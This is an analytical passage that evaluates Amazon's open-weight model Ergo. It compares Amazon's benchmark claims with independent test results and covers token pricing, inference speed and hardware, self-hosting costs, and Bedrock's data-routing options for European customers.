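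Artificial Analysis, not Amazon, measured one of the low scores, Nemotron 3 Ultra's 3.0 on AutomationBench-AA. The next-weakest models scored 45.6 on that benchmark. A fault in Amazon's setup therefore can't fully explain the low scores. Artificial Analysis counts tasks that end in an error as zero, so its result might also reflect trouble with the format of the commands. Nemotron's 78.7 on GDPval-AA shows that it can produce reasonable documents, which also suggests that its main problem is using tools over many steps.

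Amazon's ranking hardly depends on this. Inkling 2 Small is the strongest American competitor on all seven coding benchmarks, and Ergo would still be first on six of them if Nvidia's model scored ten times as much. On DeepSWE, for example, Nvidia's score would rise from 3.7 to 37, against Ergo's 74.2. The exception is FrontierSWE v2, where it would rise from 3.6 to 36, against Ergo's 31.5. A tenfold error seems unlikely, but Nvidia's customers would be wise to look for another test before they rule the model out.

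The missing models are a bigger problem for Amazon's comparison with open-weight models in general. The comparison includes no DeepSeek model, although Artificial Analysis uses DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the fixed point of its current GDPval-AA scale. The comparison also omits Alibaba's Qwen3.8 and Tencent's Hy4, one of the open models Rogge tested in November.

These three developers are Chinese, so their absence doesn't affect Ergo's rank among American models, but it can affect its rank among all open-weight models. Ergo is second to Kimi on seven benchmarks, and a better result from DeepSeek or Alibaba would move it to third. Amazon claims only that Ergo beats every open-weight model "we tested" on the held-out tasks. For a buyer who has no objection to Chinese models, that claim covers only seven rivals, which Amazon chose.

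## Do independent tests agree with Amazon?

Independent tests largely agree with Amazon's. Outside testers put Ergo ahead of the other American open-weight models, behind Kimi K3.1 Pro and far behind the best closed models, the same order as in Amazon's table. But outsiders can't run Amazon's private tasks, the only ones on which Ergo clearly beats Kimi.

### Ergo's score on the Intelligence Index

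The broadest outside result is Ergo's score of 38 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of nine tests. Cornelißen reports that score and cites The Register for Kimi K3.1 Pro's score of 47. The table also includes scores from Artificial Analysis' *Amazon Bedrock*, its *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026) and its October article introducing the current version of the index (2026).

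| Model | Status | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | closed | 59 |
| GPT-6 Astra | closed | 57 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | open-weight | 47 |
| Ergo | open-weight | 38 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | closed | 36 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | open-weight | 32 |
| GLM 5.3 | open-weight | 32 |
| Inkling 2 Small | open-weight | 31 |

These scores date from different weeks, and small corrections to the index can change them. In October, Opus 5.5 scored 58 and Kimi scored 46.

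The index, which covers much more than coding, supports Amazon's claim to have the best American open-weight model. On November 5, Artificial Analysis expected Inkling 2 Small to become the highest-scoring open-weight model from outside China once its weights were released, but Ergo scores seven points higher.

Amazon left DeepSeek out of its comparison, but this probably didn't hide a stronger competitor. According to Artificial Analysis, no model with downloadable weights scored above 32 as of late October, when Moonshot AI had not yet released Kimi's weights.

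The index also supports DeSantis's concession about the best closed models. Ergo trails Opus 5.5 by 21 points, more than twice its gap with Kimi. Even at its low effort setting, Opus 5.5 scored 35 in October, almost as much as Ergo.

Older scores may not be comparable with these because the index's tests can change between versions. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* gives that model 55, but under version 4.3.2, which used a different set of tests. Comparing that 55 with Ergo's 38 would nearly double the gap between the models.

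### What the index measures

Artificial Analysis multiplies each test's score by its weight and adds up the results. Four of the nine tests also appear in Amazon's table.

| Test | Weight | Subject | In Amazon's table? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | 15% | long business projects | yes |
| AutomationBench-AA | 5% | office work across several applications | yes |
| GDP.pdf | 5% | questions about long PDF documents | no |
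| FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | changes to open-source software | no |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | technical work in a terminal | yes |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | 15% | scientific work in a terminal | yes |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | 10% | physics research problems | no |
| AA-Omniscience | 15% | factual recall | no |
| HLE-Diamond | 10% | difficult exam questions | no |

FrontierCode 2.0 is a private benchmark from Cognition, which makes the Devin coding agent. Its 132 tasks are graded on whether the person in charge of the software would accept the model's change. A change that fails any essential check scores zero.

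CritPt v2 began with 70 physics problems. Artificial Analysis removed the 30 that seven leading models had solved on all five attempts, which left 40 hard ones. HLE-Diamond has 1,000 questions, half testing knowledge and half testing reasoning. It is a cleaned-up version of Humanity's Last Exam, a well-known collection of expert questions. An answer in GDP.pdf counts only if it meets every item on the grader's list.

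AA-Omniscience uses 3,000 factual questions to measure a model's accuracy and how often it makes things up instead of declining to answer. Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly and 15 wrongly, and declines to answer the other 45. Its hallucination rate is 25 percent, because it gave a wrong answer to 15 of the 60 questions it didn't get right. Accuracy makes up 10 percent of the index, and avoiding hallucinations makes up 5 percent.

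### Why Kimi leads Ergo by nine points

Ergo comes second to Kimi on seven of the twelve rows in Amazon's table and beats it on four, so a nine-point gap may seem surprising. One possible explanation is that Ergo is weak at recall, exam questions and physics, which Amazon's table leaves out.

The four shared tests make it possible to check this. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Kimi leads by 17.1 points in Amazon's runs. The test makes up 10 percent of the index, so this lead adds 1.7 index points. Terminal-Bench Science adds 2.2 points and AutomationBench-AA adds 0.2.

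AA-Briefcase is harder to include because its score is an Elo rating, which Artificial Analysis has to convert to the scale of the other tests. If 20 Elo points count as one point out of 100, Kimi's lead of 57 Elo points adds 0.4. The four tests then account for 4.5 of the nine points, leaving 4.5 for the other five tests. The next table repeats the calculation for two other open-weight models, with a plus sign where Ergo is ahead.

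| Ergo compared with | Whole index | Four tests in Amazon's table | Five other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | −9 | −4.5 | −4.5 |
| GLM 5.3 | +6 | +4.5 | +1.5 |
| Inkling 2 Small | +7 | +8.0 | −1.0 |

The numbers in the last column are approximate. Rounding in the index scores could change each by a point, and converting the Elo ratings differently could change them by almost as much. The numbers also rely on Amazon's Terminal-Bench scores for Ergo. If Artificial Analysis measured lower scores, the four shared tests would account for more of Kimi's lead.

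The tests for which Amazon didn't publish results make up 55 percent of the index and account for about half of Kimi's nine-point lead, so Kimi is on average about as far ahead on the tests Amazon published as on the others. The lead is surprising mainly because Amazon emphasizes ranks, which don't show the size of a gap. Ergo is second among open-weight models on Terminal-Bench 4.0 whether it trails Kimi by one point or by 17. Several of the tests on which Ergo matches or beats Kimi, including FMR-Bench and FrontierSWE v2, aren't in the index.

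The comparison with Inkling 2 Small further supports the explanation. Ergo's whole lead over that model comes from the four tests in Amazon's table, and the two models are roughly level on the other five. A buyer who saw only Amazon's table would overestimate how much better Ergo is across the full range of subjects. The pattern makes some sense for a model built for agentic tasks, since all four tests in Amazon's table consist of such tasks, while AA-Omniscience and HLE-Diamond consist of questions the model must answer without tools.

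Component scores for Ergo's competitors help narrow down where the remaining 4.5 points of Kimi's lead come from.

| Test | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Inkling 2 Small | Best model in October |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 28% or less | 25% | Opus 5.5, 46% |
| HLE-Diamond | 37% | 29% | Opus 5.5, 68% |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | 45% | not given | GPT-6 Astra, 72% |
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | not given | 34% | not given |

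Kimi scored at most 28 percent on FrontierCode, since that was the best result for an open-weight model, set by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, according to the October article. If Ergo does about as well as Inkling there, Kimi can gain less than half an index point from the test. On GDP.pdf, Kimi may have an advantage with charts because it can read images and Ergo can't. But the best model of all scored only 33 percent, and the test has a weight of 5 percent, so Kimi would gain less than 1.7 points even if Ergo scored zero.

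Most of the 4.5 points therefore probably come from the three tests of recall, exam questions and physics. If all 4.5 do, Kimi leads Ergo by an average of about 13 points on those tests. This is an inference, because neither Amazon nor Cornelißen gives Ergo's separate scores on these tests. Ergo could also be ahead of Kimi on FrontierCode, and would then be further behind on the rest.

### Did Amazon test its competitors fairly?

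Artificial Analysis tested some of the same models as Amazon on the same tests, so readers can use its scores to check whether Amazon set up the competing models badly.

| Model and test | Amazon's run | Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 63.3 | 67 |
| Inkling 2 Small, Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 12.9 | 13 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, Terminal-Bench Science | 35.7 | 34 |
| Opus 5.5, Terminal-Bench Science | 61.2 | 59 |
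| GPT-6 Astra, Terminal-Bench Science | 67.9 | 63 |

The results are close, and in three of the five cases Amazon reported a higher score for the competitor than Artificial Analysis did. The largest difference in Amazon's favor, on Kimi's Terminal-Bench 4.0 result, is two or three tasks out of 66, which could be chance or a difference in settings. Ergo ranks second among open-weight models on that test, behind Kimi, whose 67 percent was the best score of any model Artificial Analysis had measured on it by October.

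This is good evidence that Amazon's comparison is broadly fair to these models. It doesn't show that Ergo's own scores are right, because Amazon's engineers could have found unusually good settings for Ergo. It also covers only five scores, and none are for Nemotron 3 Ultra, whose near-zero results most need a second test.

### Agent Arena

On December 1, Ergo entered Agent Arena, Code Arena: WebDev and Text Arena, three websites where people try AI models on their own tasks. All of its scores were still pending at the time, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon Ergo Enters Three AI Testing Arenas With 1.1 Trillion Parameters* (2026).

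EconoTimes reported that by December 4, Ergo had scored 1,108 in Agent Arena, placing it fourth among open-weight models and 32nd overall. It led the American open-weight models, four points ahead of Inkling 2 Small. In the Work, Coding and Steering categories, it ranked third among open-weight models. EconoTimes gives no scores for Text Arena or Code Arena but says that Inkling is still ahead in general chat.

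In the usual kind of arena, a user sends one request to two models without knowing which is which, then picks the better answer. The site turns many such votes into ratings. If model A has rating a and model B has rating b, the expected share of comparisons that A wins is:

1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400))

The site calculates the ratings that best fit all the votes, so a win against a strong model raises a rating more than a win against a weak one. Two models with equal ratings should each win half the time. A model with a 100-point lead should win 64 percent of the time, and one with a four-point lead should win 50.6 percent.

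A difference that small takes many comparisons to establish. After 2,000 with opponents of similar strength, a model's rating has a margin of error of about 15 points in either direction. Reducing the margin to four points would take about 29,000.

EconoTimes gives only a rough guide to Agent Arena, which combines user experience with data on whether the models completed their tasks. It doesn't explain how the two are combined, and gives neither a margin of error nor the number of sessions for Ergo. The millions of sessions it mentions cover the whole ranking, and Ergo had been public for only three days. The four-point lead is probably within the margin of error, so it's safest to treat Ergo and Inkling 2 Small as tied.

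A tie is a weaker result for Ergo than its score on AutomationBench-AA, where Artificial Analysis measured 70.0 for Ergo and 45.6 for Inkling. Both are independent tests of agentic work, but arena users choose their own tasks, and many of these may be easy enough for both models. Users also notice things that a benchmark doesn't measure, such as how clearly a model explains what it did, but they may miss mistakes that an automatic check would catch, such as a wrong formula in row 300 of a spreadsheet.

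For a company choosing between the two models, AutomationBench-AA is the better guide to how well they do complicated office jobs that have to be done exactly right. Agent Arena is more useful for predicting whether employees will like using them.

### A user test in Japanese

Amazon's announcement contains no results for languages other than English. Within hours of the launch, a developer with the pen name はしもと (Hashimoto, 2026) compared Ergo with seven other open-weight models on Bedrock in *【速報】AWSが1.1兆パラメータの怪物「Amazon Ergo」を投下！*. The developer wrote 40 questions in Japanese for the test, covering facts, arithmetic, following instructions and code. The questions also test whether a model slips into another language or invents details about things that don't exist.

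Each model answered every question twice. Ergo got 78 of 80 answers right and tied for third place. The top model, Kimi K3.1, got all 80 right. It is apparently a different version from the K3.1 Pro in Amazon's table.

The two models differ by only one question, which Ergo got wrong both times. If they were equally good, either would be equally likely to come out ahead by one question. Kimi's true error rate could also be well above zero despite its perfect score, since a model that fails 7 percent of such questions would still have about a 1 in 18 chance of getting all 40 right. はしもと found no statistically significant difference and warns readers to treat gaps of one or two questions as noise.

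The questions were also too easy to rank the best models. It would take about 1,200 of them to reliably distinguish a model with 97.5 percent accuracy from one with 99 percent. A smaller set of harder questions would work better, because good models would get more of them wrong.

Ergo once answered a Japanese question entirely in Chinese, and another time mixed in Korean words. One case isn't enough to show how often this happens. If the Chinese answer was one of the 80 answers, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 15. Models trained on several languages sometimes switch between them, so the Chinese answer doesn't prove that Amazon trained Ergo on a Chinese model's outputs.

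A company using Ergo for Japanese customers can guard against this fairly easily with a small program that checks the language of each answer and prompts Ergo again if the language is wrong. Factual mistakes in Japanese are harder to catch automatically, so the company would need a much larger test on its own material.

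## How fast is Ergo, and what does it cost to run?

On Bedrock, Ergo costs $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens, and it writes more than 400 tokens per second, according to Millward. A faster mode called Turbo reaches 2,200 tokens per second, but Amazon offers it only as a limited preview and hasn't announced its price. The longest output Ergo allows takes about five minutes and 20 seconds at 400 tokens per second, and would take just under a minute in Turbo mode.

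Both speeds are Amazon's own figures. On December 3, ModelIndex had no measured speed for Ergo from any host.

### Prices on Bedrock and elsewhere

A company that sends Ergo 10 million tokens and gets 2 million back pays $10 for the input and $6 for the output, or $16 in total. At the prices ModelIndex lists for Nova Premier, the same amount of text would cost $50.

Amazon charges $0.03 per million tokens for cached input, which is text the server processed in an earlier request and whose results it saved. If all 10 million input tokens were cached, the bill would fall to $6.30. A real bill would be higher, because the server has to process text once before it can reuse the results.

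Caching matters most for agents, because an agent normally resends its whole history at every step. Suppose an agent starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions and code and works for 50 steps. Each step adds 2,000 tokens to the history, 500 of them written by Ergo. In total, the agent sends 3.45 million input tokens, but only 118,000 of them are new. The job costs $3.53 without caching and $0.29 with it.

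The table compares the prices on ModelIndex, in dollars per million tokens, and gives the cost of 10 million input and 2 million output tokens.

| Host | Input | Cached input | Output | Bill, nothing cached | Bill, all input cached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InferenceNet | $0.90 | $0.027 | $2.70 | $14.40 | $5.67 |
| Bedrock, global routing | $1.00 | $0.03 | $3.00 | $16.00 | $6.30 |
| Featherless, Morph, Pareto Inference | $1.00 | $0.03 | $3.00 | $16.00 | $6.30 |
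| Io Net | $1.00 | $0.08 | $3.00 | $16.00 | $6.80 |
| Reka | $1.00 | $0.10 | $3.00 | $16.00 | $7.00 |
| Bedrock, US routing | $1.10 | $0.033 | $3.30 | $17.60 | $6.93 |

Most hosts match Amazon's main prices, so the price of cached input is the one to compare. Bedrock's global service and Reka charge the same for new input and output, but the 50-step job would cost $0.53 on Reka, about 80 percent more than on Bedrock.

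ModelIndex also lists each host's uptime, which ranged from 94.9 to 100 percent. Ergo had been out for less than two days, so a two-hour outage would have lowered a host's uptime by more than 4 percentage points.

### Why memory limits speed

A language model handles a request in two phases (Dotson, 2026, *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference*). In the first, called prefill, it processes the whole prompt. The chips can work on thousands of tokens together, so they use each parameter many times after reading it from memory. Prefill speed therefore depends mostly on how fast the chips can do arithmetic.

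In the second phase, decode, the model generates its output one token at a time because each token depends on the ones before it. The chips read the parameters from memory again for every token but do little arithmetic with each parameter, so they spend most of their time waiting for data.

Dolejš writes in *Amazon představil Trainium3SR* that a chip has to load all the model's weights for each token. This overstates the load for a mixture-of-experts model, which needs only its active parameters for each token. Ergo's 55 billion active parameters take up about 29 gigabytes in its four-bit format. Generating 400 tokens per second for one user therefore requires reading about 12 terabytes per second, and generating 2,200 requires about 64.

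One of Nvidia's B200 chips can read 8 terabytes per second from memory, according to Vultr's *NVIDIA HGX B200*. A server with eight of them could in theory read 64 terabytes per second, just enough to match Turbo mode for a single user. In practice it would fall short, because chips don't reach their maximum bandwidth and lose time exchanging results with one another.

The real requirement could well be higher. Every token uses a shared set of roughly 21 billion parameters, which Amazon probably left at 16 bits. If its servers also keep them at 16 bits, each token needs about 60 gigabytes, and both bandwidth figures double.

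Speculative decoding can reduce the amount of data read per token. A small, fast model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. When the predictions are right, the large model produces several tokens for one round of reading. A mixture of experts gains less from this than a dense model, because different tokens use different experts. If Ergo's router chose experts at random, four tokens would use about 30 experts per layer instead of 8. With everything at four bits, the data read per token would fall only from 29 to 20 gigabytes, even if all four predictions were right. It isn't known whether Amazon uses speculative decoding for Ergo.

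Some of Ergo's speed comes from its design. In *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon*, Xie, Ahmad and Chu (2026), of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, report that three of every four attention layers process only a limited stretch of recent text. Those layers read much less stored data when the context is long. The experts also use a simple function, ReLU², which turns negative numbers into zero and squares the rest. It needs fewer parameters than the usual choice, and a server can skip some calculations that involve zeros.

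A host can also process many users' tokens together, which is called batching. Each time the chips read a parameter, they use it for everyone who needs it, so the cost per token falls. But a larger batch takes longer to process, so each user's text appears more slowly. Every host has to balance price against speed, and running a chip at its top speed for one user isn't the cheapest way to run it.

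### Turbo mode

High-end AI chips keep a model's parameters in high-bandwidth memory, which sits next to the processor. Trainium3SR, the system behind Turbo mode, adds a second type of chip with SRAM, a faster kind of memory built into the processor. Trainium3 handles prefill, which is limited by arithmetic, and the SRAM chip handles decode. According to Dolejš, Amazon calls 2,200 tokens per second a record for models in Ergo's class.

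SRAM takes up far more chip space than ordinary memory for the same amount of data. Ergo is difficult to fit in SRAM because all its experts have to be in memory. If each chip held one gigabyte, the smallest version of Ergo would fill 626 chips. Amazon has not yet disclosed some details of the system, as Xie and colleagues note, so the real number may be quite different.

This may be why capacity is limited. Peter DeSantis said in the launch keynote that Amazon would add more in the new year and adapt other models, including its partners' models, to Trainium3SR. Turbo mode will probably cost more than the standard service because Amazon has to reserve a large group of chips for fast responses, but Amazon could price it low to attract customers.

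### Time and cost per task

Prices per token can be misleading, because one model may generate twice as many tokens as another for the same job. Amazon therefore also compared Ergo with Kimi K3.1 Pro on AI SWE, its private set of software engineering tasks. The last row of the table shows the cost per task divided by the success rate.

| | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Ergo compared with Kimi |
|---|---|---|---|
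| Average time per task | 14.3 minutes | 21.7 minutes | 34% less |
| Average cost per task | $1.41 | $1.58 | 11% less |
| Tasks solved | 65.4% | 58.6% | 6.8 points more |
| Cost per solved task | $2.16 | $2.70 | 20% less |

Ergo finishes about 4.2 tasks per hour and Kimi about 2.8, so Amazon's claim that Ergo is "50% faster" is correct if speed means tasks per hour. Ergo takes about a third less time per task, though a reader could easily take the claim to mean half the time.

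Ergo's cost advantage is larger per solved task than per attempted task, because Amazon also pays for failed attempts. The larger advantage is less certain, because the difference in success rates could be luck. If the two models had the same success rate, Ergo's advantage per solved task would fall to 11 percent, the same as per attempted task.

Much of the time difference may come from the hardware rather than the model. Amazon says that models of similar ability usually run at less than half of Ergo's speed on Trainium3. If Ergo writes 400 tokens per second, Kimi writes 200, and both write about 178,000 tokens per task, Ergo would spend 7.4 minutes writing and Kimi 14.8. Each would have 6.9 minutes left for everything else, such as reading prompts and running tests, so writing speed alone would explain the entire gap.

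That number of tokens is plausible, since it would cost $0.53 on Bedrock and leave $0.88 of Ergo's $1.41 for input. Another possibility is that Ergo writes less than Kimi or takes fewer steps. Amazon could settle the question by publishing the number of tokens each model used, or by running both on the same chips.

The difference matters to anyone who runs Ergo outside AWS. If the explanation is speed alone, a company whose own servers generate 200 tokens per second would wait 21.7 minutes for Ergo too. By the same numbers, Turbo mode would cut the generation time to 1.3 minutes, but the other 6.9 minutes would remain. The whole task would take 8.2 minutes, so a fivefold increase in generation speed would make the agent only 1.7 times as fast.

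Amazon's chips may also explain part of the low cost. *AWS Challenger* (Chen, Shan and Gao, 2026) found that Trainium3 matches or beats Nvidia's GB300 on the cost of generating tokens. Still, Ergo's price doesn't depend entirely on Amazon's hardware. Amazon won't start selling Trainium3 to outside companies until 2027, according to Xie and colleagues, so other hosts presumably run Ergo mostly on different chips. One of them already charges 10 percent less than Bedrock, though that price may not last, because new hosts sometimes accept losses to win customers.

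For most companies, these differences are small compared with the cost of failed tasks. If an engineer needs an hour to fix each failure and an hour costs $100, a batch of 100 AI SWE tasks costs $3,601 with Ergo, including $141 for the model, and $4,298 with Kimi. Opus 5.5 fails on about 15 of the 100, so a company could pay up to $21 per task for it without spending more than it would with Ergo. Cheap tokens are worth more on work where failures are easy to notice and don't cost much, such as a first draft of software tests.

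### Hardware and software for self-hosting

A company that runs Ergo itself needs enough memory for the parameters and the intermediate results of every conversation in progress. According to Cornelißen, the SGLang guide gives a minimum of four GB300 or eight B200 chips for the four-bit version. Gupta, in *Amazon’s Ergo puts a price on keeping AI data in house*, also mentions servers with eight of Nvidia's older H200 chips.

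| Server | Total memory | Left over with the 626 GB version | Left over with the 1.17 TB version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four GB300 | 1,152 GB | 526 GB | does not fit |
| Eight B200 | 1,432 GB | 806 GB | 262 GB |
| Eight H200 | 1,128 GB | 502 GB | does not fit |

Four B200 chips would have 716 gigabytes of memory, which is enough to load the smallest version but leaves only 90 gigabytes for conversations. That would be tight for serving several users at once with long contexts. The uncompressed version is 2.22 terabytes and needs two full B200 servers.

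Software support for Ergo was limited at first. Amazon provides ready-made packages for SGLang and vLLM, the two programs it recommends. But Cornelißen reported on December 2 that Ergo worked only with a preview version of vLLM, and not at all with llama.cpp, which many people use to run models on their own computers. The Hugging Face page shows the standard command for installing vLLM, which normally fetches the latest stable version, so someone who followed it that day would probably have gotten an error. TechCrunch, quoted by Slashdot, also found it unclear how easy it would be at first to run a model that Amazon had optimized for its own chips.

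### When self-hosting is cheaper

A server with eight B200 or H200 chips costs $400,000 to $500,000, according to price guides that Gupta cites. Spread over four years, $450,000 comes to about $13 an hour. Electricity adds perhaps $1.40 an hour, if the server and its cooling use 14 kilowatts at $0.10 per kilowatt-hour. The total is about $125,000 a year, whether or not anyone uses the server.

At $1.41 each, that would pay for about 240 AI SWE tasks a day on Bedrock. If the company also needs half of an engineer's time, at $100,000 per year, the total would pay for nearly 440. A company with 50 programmers who each give Ergo two or three tasks a day would therefore spend less by paying by the token. One with several hundred programmers might save money with its own server, if the server can handle the load.

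A company that rents a server avoids buying one but still pays for idle hours. In *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200*, SemiAnalysis gives rental prices of $1.22 to $2.05 per chip-hour, or roughly $10 to $16 per hour for eight chips. In its test, each chip processed 982 tokens per second, with eight input tokens for every output token. DeepSeek R1 has 37 billion active parameters, so Ergo might run at about two-thirds of that speed. A fully busy server would then process about $23 worth of text per hour at Bedrock's prices. To break even, the company would have to keep the server busy 42 to 71 percent of the time.

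Few companies use a coding model that steadily. A model used ten hours a day on weekdays is in use for only 30 percent of the week. DigitalOcean, a cloud company, calculated that for one workload on identical hardware, a million tokens cost $0.64 when the chips were busy 73 percent of the time and $1.17 when they were busy 40 percent of the time. Batching has an even larger effect. On one H200, tokens cost 44 times as much when the chip handled one request at a time as when it was full.

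In the one reported test of Ergo, the website ComputingForGeeks rented a server with eight H200 chips, and Gupta reports that running the model there cost about twice as much as on Bedrock. By the estimate above, a company would pay that much if its server were busy 20 to 35 percent of the time, although early software could also have raised the cost by slowing the test.

Bedrock is harder to beat than these figures suggest. The estimate counts all input at full price, but Amazon gives a 97 percent discount on cached text, which is most of what agents send. SemiAnalysis also measured its result at 50 tokens per second for each user, an eighth of Bedrock's stated speed. A self-hosted server could respond faster, but it would then serve fewer people, which would raise the cost of each token.

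Self-hosting makes the most sense for companies that already own suitable servers, can run automated work overnight, or must keep their data on site. Gupta cites a survey by the research firm Futurum in which 42 percent of businesses used open-weight models in production, mostly for routine and sensitive work. For sensitive work, it may be reasonable to pay twice as much for control.

### Bedrock's data terms and regions

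According to Cornelißen, AWS says that Bedrock doesn't store the text customers send to Ergo or use it for training. AWS's *Regional availability by models* describes three options for where Amazon processes the text. With in-Region processing, a request stays in the AWS region the customer chose. With geographic routing, Bedrock can move it within an area such as the EU or the United States. With global routing, Bedrock can send it to any commercial AWS region that supports the model.

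American customers can pay 10 percent more than the global routing price to keep Ergo's processing inside the United States. European customers have no equivalent option. Cornelißen reports that AWS regions such as Frankfurt and Zurich offer Ergo only with global routing, so a request from a German company may go to a data center on another continent.

This can be legal under EU data protection law, which allows companies to send personal data abroad if they have a legal basis, such as an EU decision that the receiving country protects data adequately, or standard contract terms approved by the European Commission. But global routing makes compliance harder, because the company has to consider every country where Bedrock might process the data. A hospital or public agency that has promised to keep data in the EU can't use the service for that data, even though Amazon deletes it afterward.

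Switching to another host may not help. None of the nine offers on ModelIndex was labeled as European on December 3, though some hosts may have servers in Europe. Until AWS adds EU routing or a European host appears, the safest option for such a customer is to run Ergo on servers it owns or rents in the EU. Gupta points out that the most cautious European buyers therefore face the highest bill.
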